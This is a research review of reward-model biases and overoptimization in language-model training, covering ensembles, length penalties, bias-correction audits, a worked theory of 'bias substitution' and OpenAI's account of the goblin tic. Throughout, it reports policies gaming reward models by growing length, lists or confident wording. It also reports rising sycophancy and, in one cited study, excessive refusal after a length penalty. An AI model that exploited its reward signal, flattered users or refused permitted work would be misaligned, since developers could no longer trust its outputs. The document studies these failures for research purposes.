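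They compared three ways of combining the scores. The first was the average and the second was the lowest of the five. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = average − λ × variance

With best-of-N, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores led to no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization on noisy labels. With PPO, the first two methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

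Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a source document, which used factual-consistency labels instead of preferences.

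The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest Reddit reward models, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's answers also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Many of their natural errors were therefore specific to individual models, and an ensemble could reduce them. On the Reddit task, best-of-N beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with ensembles that shared pretraining, and 90% with ensembles of separately pretrained models.

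But some errors were common to the whole ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the policies' answers for large changes and found five:

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence shared with the source text doubled |
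| Factual summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| Factual summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes. Lists are the most surprising change because they appeared in roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so a check of the data would have found no skew towards them. The data did have a slight skew in length and copying, which reinforcement learning greatly amplified.

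Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by saying that ensembles capture uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. When optimization moves the policy toward such answers, every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They didn't measure the harm from each change separately, so some of the new lists may have been improvements. Still, evaluation with a separate judge based on Google's PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with a large T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, as we would expect if the T5 models shared errors with their evaluator.

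The two studies also differ in their models, data and evaluation, so the human labels may not account for the whole contrast. The studies could detect different kinds of error, which is likely one reason for it. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which adds noise but no consistent preference for any feature. If their gold model scored lists higher, that counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors by counting features in the answers. A gold score alone would not have revealed those errors.

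### A bias in one member or in all five

We can work out how each method of combining scores would treat a bias planted in a single reward model. Suppose five members each give an answer 1 point, and a phrase adds 5 points to the score of any member that has the bias. With λ = 0.5, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N, the answer with the phrase gets these scores:

| Members with the bias | Average | Median | Lowest | Average minus variance penalty |
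|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging reduces the planted bonus from 5 points to 1, which a policy can still exploit, as Coste and colleagues point out. Taking the median or the lowest score removes the bonus in this example. The variance penalty makes the phrase lower the total score, but only because the bonus is so large. A 1-point bonus in one member would raise the average by 0.2 and the penalty by only 0.08, so the phrase would still raise the total. When all five members have the bias, their scores agree and none of these methods detects it.

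It matters here whether reward models share a bias, which doesn't depend strictly on whether the bias was planted or natural. Zhang and colleagues planted their format pairs in the training data, so five reward models trained on that data would probably all learn to prefer bold type. CHERRL adds its bonus to the judge's final score, so no ensemble of judges could remove it. By contrast, the ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' study worked as well as they did because many natural errors were not shared.

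Planting a bias in only one member makes ensembles look more effective than they are against biases that annotators or pretraining give to every member. Later designs may make such shared biases more common. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists more efficient ensembles that put several output layers on one model or train a small set of extra weights for each member. The members of these ensembles share a pretrained model, and ensembles of that kind were less diverse in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

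### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues tested bias substitution by penalizing length during an ordinary training run. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. They trained with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using

score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four random seeds for each setting. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer is worth 2.7 points.

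After training, they asked the policy 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which have free-form answers, and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. They also tested it on MMLU, which is multiple choice. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
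| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row is the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

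The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no sign of a problem. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by four. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must have caused them. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which uses tokens and which reward models already score lower. Fein and colleagues' tests make this plausible, since this same reward model nearly always scored an answer higher when it did not open with an expression of doubt.

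The experiment gives weaker evidence for a shift from length to confidence than for harm from the penalty. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. About four fifths of that increase came from more wrong answers and a fifth from higher stated confidence. A switch from hedged to confident wording wouldn't by itself make the policy forget facts. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the score depended more on confidence after training, and they didn't measure refusals. They tried only one combination of policy, reward model and training data. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

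A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to a feature unrelated to quality, such as a particular harmless word. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the extra optimization pressure in general. If it didn't, the connection between length and other features would be a more likely cause.

The length penalty is formally a planted bias, because the researchers chose the feature and set the exact size of the penalty. The natural biases came from the underlying reward model. Length changed in the planned direction, but the harm appeared in measures that the penalty didn't cover. In CHERRL, where the planted term was a bonus, Wang and colleagues could see the judge's clean score level off or fall once exploitation began. The policies that exploited the bonus also retained less of their ability on the kind of task they had trained on. The clean score can reflect such a loss,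 but it doesn't show which other features changed.

The same length penalty seems to have had a different result in another experiment. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied it with PPO to three other policies and a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. If both accounts are right, the side effects of a length penalty depend on the policy and reward model, so an experimenter can't know in advance which feature to count.

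### Published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. The corrections were Fein and colleagues' probe and a method from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length across a set of answers and subtracts it from the scores. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one answer before correction and one after.

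Across pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 150 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 350 and 450 words that both score 4. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight-line fit across all four answers finds that scores rise by 0.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line to correct for length leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.9 points below the shorter one, which creates a preference for short answers that wasn't there before.

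The next table shows the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answer chosen after correction with the one chosen before, so a rate below 50% means the correction made the choices worse.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After probe | After curve | Win rate, probe | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
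| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The curve changed the preference of all three Skywork models from longer answers to shorter ones. On GSM8K's math problems, it had the opposite effect and left all five reward models with a preference for longer solutions. Accuracy on those problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the AllenAI model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others. The effects on AlpacaEval win rates were also small. The researchers used one standard strength for the curve instead of tuning it to each reward model.

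The probe did better, bringing the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts closer to zero for every reward model and improving four of the five win rates. The AllenAI model's win rate fell to 46.2%, even though its correlation had almost disappeared. The probe may have removed something useful along with length, or selection may have shifted to another bias. The researchers didn't measure other features of the selected answers, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

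An experimenter can correct for a planted bonus by subtracting exactly what was added, whatever the prompts and however far the policy has moved. Correcting for a natural bias requires using some set of answers to estimate how much to subtract, and the estimate may be wrong for the answers compared during optimization.

### How length and sycophancy move together

Bias substitution requires correlated features. To test whether length and sycophancy are correlated, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, so they counted an answer as sycophantic if it endorsed the poster's behaviour.

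Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This is the opposite of the common expectation that sycophantic answers are wordy. Telling people they did nothing wrong may take less text than explaining what they did wrong. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy on prompts like these.

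The link depends on how the researchers measured sycophancy. The figure above uses an AI judge's label for each answer. When they used a separate yes-or-no verdict from the same models, the difference shrank to 15 characters and was no longer statistically clear. The two labels agreed on only 72% of answers, but the verdict came from a different query, so it doesn't describe the text whose length they measured. The GRPO experiment didn't show the predicted rise in sycophancy either. The policy abandoned a right answer when the user questioned it at a rate of 0.58 without the penalty, 0.65 at λ = 4 and 0.60 at λ = 8, with no significant change. But giving way under questioning and endorsing bad conduct are different behaviours, so a length penalty might affect one and not the other.

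A more direct test would train a policy to exploit one bias and then measure the other. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that optimizing a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. The two exploits reportedly occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations, and a detector trained on one also recognized the other. These results would be strong evidence that natural biases can increase together under optimization.

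It would also have to account for two results that suggest otherwise. In Beigi and colleagues' work, the length exploit was wordiness, so sycophancy rose with longer answers, whereas on the Reddit posts it accompanied shorter ones. Fein and colleagues could largely isolate length with a single probe but could barely detect agreement with one. The relationship between the two biases may vary with the prompt and the reward model. If so, a developer who penalizes length can't assume that sycophancy will always move in the same direction.

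### The missing matched comparison

None of these studies optimizes policies against a natural and a planted version of the same bias at the same strength, so some of the apparent contrast could come from differences in their models, tasks and measures. Zhang and colleagues came close when they trained DPO and PPO policies on planted format biases, but the natural comparisons came from other teams' reward models.

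Their reward models would be a good starting point for a matched test. One trained on unmodified data and another trained on data with planted bold pairs chose bold type almost equally often in paired tests. A researcher could check that bold type also adds a similar number of points to both models' scores, then optimize a copy of the same policy against each. Measuring lists, length and confident wording as well as bold type would show whether other features increase along with bold under the natural bias. Repeating the runs with the credit for bold removed from both reward models would show whether those features then increase faster under the natural one.

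## Theory of single and correlated biases

None of the experiments so far matched a natural bias with a planted one, but we can work out on paper how each should respond to the same optimization. The calculation starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β. Written as a formula, it is

optimal probability of answer y = (starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the score and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy q, we can rewrite the quantity that training maximizes as

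average score − β × (KL divergence of q from the starting policy) = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of q from the optimal policy)

The term β log Z is the same for every q and a KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when q is the optimal policy. Physicists know this exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

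The formula also gives an estimate of the result of optimization without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 8,192 answers to each prompt from the starting policy, reweighted them exponentially by score, and computed the average gold reward of the reweighted pool.

### Two worked cases

To see what happens to individual features, suppose that three numbers describe every answer: its quality, length and confidence. Across the starting policy's answers, each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A matrix S holds the variances and the correlations between features. The score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(score/β) then moves its centre without changing its shape, and the averages shift by

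shift = S w / β

A feature's average can therefore change because the reward model rewards that feature, or because the feature is correlated with something else that is rewarded. Lamparth and colleagues use the same model in their proofs.

The two cases below are this reference's own illustration, with β = 0.5 and numbers chosen for simple arithmetic. In the planted case, the features are independent and the weights are 1 for quality, 0.5 for length and 0 for confidence. In the natural case, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the correlations are 0.4 between quality and length, −0.5 between length and confidence, and 0 between quality and confidence. The shift in quality in the natural case, for example, is (1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 2.4.

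| Case | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Planted, length term deleted | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Natural, length term deleted | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Deleting the length term in the planted case removes the extra length and changes nothing else. In the natural case, it also lowers quality by 0.4 and raises confidence by 0.5. Both of these changes come entirely from correlations with length. Longer answers tended to be better and less confident, so rewarding length had been raising quality and lowering confidence.

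Answers are also too short under the corrected reward model. A reward model that scored only quality would increase length by 0.8, since better answers tend to be longer, but the corrected one increases it by only 0.3.

The developer can easily recover some of the lost quality by reducing β. The deletion lowers the KL divergence, which is w·Sw / (2β²) in this model, from 3.3 to 2.5, so the policy has also moved less far. Reducing β to about 0.435 returns the KL divergence to 3.3 and raises quality to 2.3, so about three quarters of the apparent loss came from weaker optimization. But it also raises confidence further, to 1.15. For this reason, Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after a correction.

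### Where the downturn comes from

So far, extra length has done no harm in itself, so the true reward never falls as optimization continues. To produce overoptimization, suppose that answers get worse as their length moves away from the starting average:

true reward = quality − ½ × length²

In the planted case, average quality is 1/β and average length is 0.5/β. The spread of lengths doesn't change, so its cost is the same before and after optimization. The gain in true reward is therefore 1/β − 1/(8β²). The KL divergence is 0.625/β², and if we write d for its square root, then 1/β = 1.265d and

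gain in true reward = 1.265d − 0.2d²

Quality grows in proportion to d, while the loss from length grows with d². The net gain peaks at d = 3.16, where the KL divergence is 10, and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to best-of-N.

Without the length term, average length stays at zero and the gain is 1.414d, which never turns down. The next table compares the two.

| β | KL divergence, with length term | Gain, with length term | KL divergence, term deleted | Gain, term deleted |
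|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |

In the natural case, suppose that confidence has the same kind of quadratic penalty as length. With all three terms in the score, the true reward peaks at 1.48, at a KL divergence of 5.1. Deleting the length term raises the peak to 1.83 and moves it to a KL divergence of 8.4. This helps a policy that is optimized hard, but the true reward still falls after the peak. At β = 0.5, the deletion makes almost no difference, raising the gain from 1.43 to 1.46. Deleting the confidence term as well raises the peak to 3.13, but the true reward still falls eventually because a policy that improves quality also makes its answers longer. In the planted case, adding a penalty for confidence would change nothing, since average confidence doesn't change.

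These results depend on strong assumptions: one prompt, a score that is linear in three known features, and training that reaches the exact optimum. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that existing theory on learning from fixed preference data typically assumes linear rewards over known features, whereas a neural reward model has to learn which features matter. With bell curves, averages can also move without limit, and the correlations stay the same however far the policy moves. In real text, the correlations may change. For example, expanding an answer from one sentence to five may make it more complete, but going from five paragraphs to ten may only add repetition.

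### Six outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policies optimized before and after the correction. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about the average true reward once we know the prompt and the other features.

| True reward | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
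|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If quality alone is the true reward, the natural case is a harmful substitution, because quality falls and confidence rises. The planted case falls under "no effect", because the deletion changes only length, which doesn't affect the true reward. If the true reward also includes the quadratic cost, the planted case becomes a success. Lamparth and colleagues found that when the starting policy's features are independent, every correction in their linear model falls under "no effect". An experiment that plants a bias on an independent feature therefore can't produce substitution or overcorrection in this model, however large the bias is.

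They add a label, audit-distribution sensitivity, for corrections whose outcome depends on the answers used to estimate them. Because exact equality never occurs in finite samples, they count a change only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. Tracking more features makes it more likely that one exceeds the margin by chance, and they accept these extra false alarms to miss fewer substitutions.

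### What an audit can and can't establish

A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on a feature in the audit distribution and subtracts that amount. It will always appear to work on the audit answers, regardless of what the optimized policy does later. The same problem arises when a projection is tested on the answers used to define its probe.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that better metrics on the audit distribution can't solve this problem. Their theorem covers any metric computed only from the audit answers, their features, their true rewards, and the reward model's scores before and after the correction, including ranking accuracy, win rates, and benchmarks such as RewardBench. No such metric can always distinguish a success from a contaminated success, a substitution, or an overcorrection.

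The proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the audit answers, the reward model, the correction and the true reward fixed. With the weights from the natural case, deleting the length term at β = 0.5 changes average quality and average confidence each by the negative of its correlation with length. Four starting policies then give four outcomes.

| Quality-length correlation | Length-confidence correlation | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
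|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Overcorrection |

An auditor who sees only the fixed audit answers gets identical results in all four rows, even if they know the true reward of every answer, because the rows differ only in what the starting policy tends to write.

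The theorem shows that audits can fail this way but doesn't show how often they do. It also assumes that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they usually do in reward model benchmarks. An auditor with enough answers from the starting policy could reweight them by e^(score/β), as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and estimate the optimized averages directly. This fails when β is so small that a few answers receive nearly all the weight, or when training produces answers that the sample doesn't contain.

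Even with a fixed starting policy, two reward models with identical ranking accuracy can produce very different policies. Doubling every score, for example, leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

The companion theorem shows that researchers can always identify the outcome if they measure the true reward and every spurious feature on the answers of both optimized policies. The proof is short because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem's practical value is in specifying what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting policies from two different model families.

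A survey of 30 published works on correcting preference-learning biases found none that reported enough to establish a success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though two of these results come from the survey's own retests. Another 12 reported improved policies but didn't track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the true reward of an optimized policy changed.

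Even the recommended measurements require a stand-in for the true reward, and they can rule out substitution only among tracked features. They also compare averages, so they would miss a policy that made half its answers longer and half shorter. Features that carry some real information about quality, as length often does, may not count as spurious, and a shift towards them would then not be substitution.

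### The same error under different starting policies

In the theorem's four rows, the same correction has opposite effects on different starting policies. The harm from an uncorrected error also depends on the starting policy. Suppose a planted phrase adds 1 point to the reward and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting policy uses the phrase in one answer out of 100, the optimal policy uses it in 99.6% of answers. If the starting policy uses it in one answer out of a million, the optimal policy uses it in only about 2%.

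The speed of training adds a further dependence, which the formula for the optimum leaves out. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest setting, the strength with which training pushes an answer up or down is

push = (current probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score)

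They used this to sort errors in the score by their effect on the true reward. An error on a very unlikely answer is benign, meaning it makes almost no difference within a given training time. Giving a high score to a bad answer is harmful, as expected. Surprisingly, giving too low a score to a mediocre answer can be beneficial.

To see why, take the rewards from one of their experiments: 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%. Its average reward is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. Training on the true reward therefore favours the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can then stay near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best one starts out rare enough. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets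 a reward of −1, its push becomes slightly negative and the policy moves straight towards the best answer.

The researchers found a similar pattern with a reward they had designed. They trained a small Qwen model on prompts with two formatting or wording constraints. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both versions tended to work. The effect of half points therefore depended on what the policy could already do. The starting probabilities don't explain everything, however, as half points sometimes worked well even when one constraint was much harder.

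The effects of errors that nobody planted also depend on the starting policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four released reward models. The reward model that led to the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. Part of the explanation is reward variance, the spread of scores across the answers a policy is likely to write. The researchers prove that training is slow when this spread is small, however accurate the reward model is. In one experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Over longer runs, true reward stopped rising sooner with the less accurate reward models, and sometimes fell.

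A correction can therefore slow training, because it removes variance as well as bias. Deleting the length term lowers the variance of the score from 1.25 to 1.00 in the worked planted case and from 1.65 to 1.25 in the natural one. After a fixed number of steps, a policy may look less biased partly because it has changed less.

Shang and colleagues tried to use their categories to choose between reward models. Their adjusted accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's current average, since training won't favour those answers. With 13 reward models and four policies, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

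The main experiments in both studies used ArmoRM as the "true" reward. ArmoRM has natural biases, such as a preference for bold type, but the researchers saw similar trends with other evaluators. Razin and colleagues prove the effect of low variance for policies that write text one token at a time, as language models do. The theorems of Shang and colleagues assume a simpler kind of policy, cover only one prompt and leave out the KL penalty.

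### Do planted biases make the problem look easier?

The worked cases support the concern that a single planted bias makes overoptimization look too easy to handle. Deleting the one known term removes the downturn completely and without side effects when features are independent, but when they are correlated it only postpones the downturn and can lower quality or increase another bias.

Correlation doesn't always make a correction harder. If length and quality are negatively correlated, deleting the length term raises quality, a better result than in the planted case. Neither harmful nor helpful side effects of this kind appear when the planted bias is independent. Correlation is also only part of the difficulty. A developer who knew every weight in the natural case could delete both biased terms, leaving a score for quality alone. A developer who deletes only the length term gets a worse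 result because the preference for confidence is unknown or ignored. Experiments with one planted bias usually remove this problem too, since the experimenters know what they planted and track it.

None of this is inherent in planting. The result of the formula Sw/β depends on the weights and the correlations, not on whether someone chose the weights on purpose. Suppose a reward model has weights of 1 for quality and 0.5 for confidence, and an experimenter adds a bonus of 0.5 for length. If the features are correlated as in the natural case, the results will be identical to the natural case's row in the table. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues used with GRPO was a planted term of this kind.

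They also planted correlated biases in a simulation. They generated preferences from a reward with terms for three features, the first of which we can call length, and an extra term for length squared. They fitted reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons, corrected them for length, and repeated this 50 times in each of eight settings. The settings covered all six outcomes, and the simulated outcome always matched the theory's prediction.

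Two of the eight settings differed only in the average length of the audit answers. Because of the squared term, the reward fell with length among short answers and rose with length among longer ones. When the audit answers were short, the estimated effect of length was −1.40, so the correction added credit for length. When they were of average length, the estimate was +1.00, so the correction took credit away. The outcome changed from a contaminated success to a harmful substitution. Every coefficient here was planted, so planted biases can also produce this difficulty, which researchers often attribute to natural ones. However, the simulated reward models had the right mathematical form for the reward they were learning, which real ones may not.

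Experimenters can also plant a bias that depends on the prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per unit of length on how-to questions and subtracts 0.5 on emails, and the features are otherwise independent. At β = 0.5, optimization makes the how-to answers one unit longer and the emails one unit shorter. If the two are equally common, average length doesn't change, an audit of the mixture finds no overall preference for length, and a correction based on it does nothing. Yet under the quadratic cost from earlier, both kinds of answer lose half a point of true reward. Only measurements for each type of prompt would reveal the bias, as they did for triple spaces in Skywork-V2-8B.

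Two differences remain even with a more realistic design. An experimenter can still remove a planted term exactly, which nobody can do with a natural bias. The experimenter also has to choose which correlations to plant. Choosing realistic ones would require measurements of natural biases under optimization, and the few existing measurements conflict even on whether sycophantic answers tend to be longer or shorter.

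## Biases that reached deployed assistants

A company's training pipeline is more complicated than any of these experiments or models. It combines several reward signals, reuses a model's answers in later training, and ends with checks before release. OpenAI has described two biases that got through this process and reached ChatGPT users. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the other was sycophancy.

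### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

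Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the start of the conversation. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

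OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

This is good evidence that training reinforced the habit, but it doesn't show that the reward favoured goblins as such. The answers were not counterfactual pairs, and an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. A figure of 76.2% could mean 16 datasets out of 21, and a reward with no preference would reach at least that figure by chance about one time in 75. It could also mean 160 out of 210, which would be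 very unlikely by chance.

If playful language earned the credit rather than the word "goblin" itself, penalizing that word to repair the reward may just lead the policy to another one, as Pang and colleagues suspected of their translation policy. OpenAI found related tics in its training data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These may have spread alongside the goblins rather than replaced them, so this isn't a demonstrated case of bias substitution.

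### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only to Nerdy conversations, but when OpenAI tracked mentions during training, the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

Mentions can rise by nearly the same proportion in other responses and still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy ones. Suppose they rise from 100 to 500 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, and from 1 to 5 per 10,000 other answers. Both rates have risen fivefold, but the Nerdy rate is still 100 times the other, and mentions are still rare in most conversations.

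The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict this spread. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward confined to Nerdy prompts wouldn't change the answers to other prompts. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes goblins more likely on some prompts can make them more likely on others.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

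OpenAI didn't run an experiment to separate the direct spread from the effect of reusing answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related controlled experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, although they planted the goblins through supervised fine-tuning, without a reward. They trained small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins and changed only the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation). One of the prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

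The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins. The special prompts assign the model a particular character or style.

| Training on goblin answers | Under the special prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a special prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model was trained only with a special prompt, the habit appeared almost entirely under that prompt. But when a model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If some of the goblin answers that OpenAI reused were produced without the Nerdy prompt, they could have helped the effect of later rewards spread to other prompts in the same way.

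The prompt's wording also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. After they added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt, the rate under other prompts fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose to 61.0%.

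The 0.4% in the table may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that the habit spread, because Zhao and colleagues measure spread in percentage points, while OpenAI measures it in relative terms. Ordinary answers hardly ever mention goblins, so even 0.4% may be a large relative increase.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Filtering required some judgement because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

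These changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already being trained. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to restore the goblin mentions. OpenAI did not report how often a model trained entirely after the changes mentions the creatures, so we can't tell how well the changes worked.

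### An accident that resembles a planted bias

The goblin habit was a natural bias, since OpenAI did not intend to reward mentions of creatures. In other respects it was much like a planted one. Researchers could count it with a word search, and much of the evidence pointed to a single reward signal. Removing it probably does little harm, because few good answers need to mention goblins. By contrast, filtering out bold type and lists made Li and colleagues' reward model less accurate.

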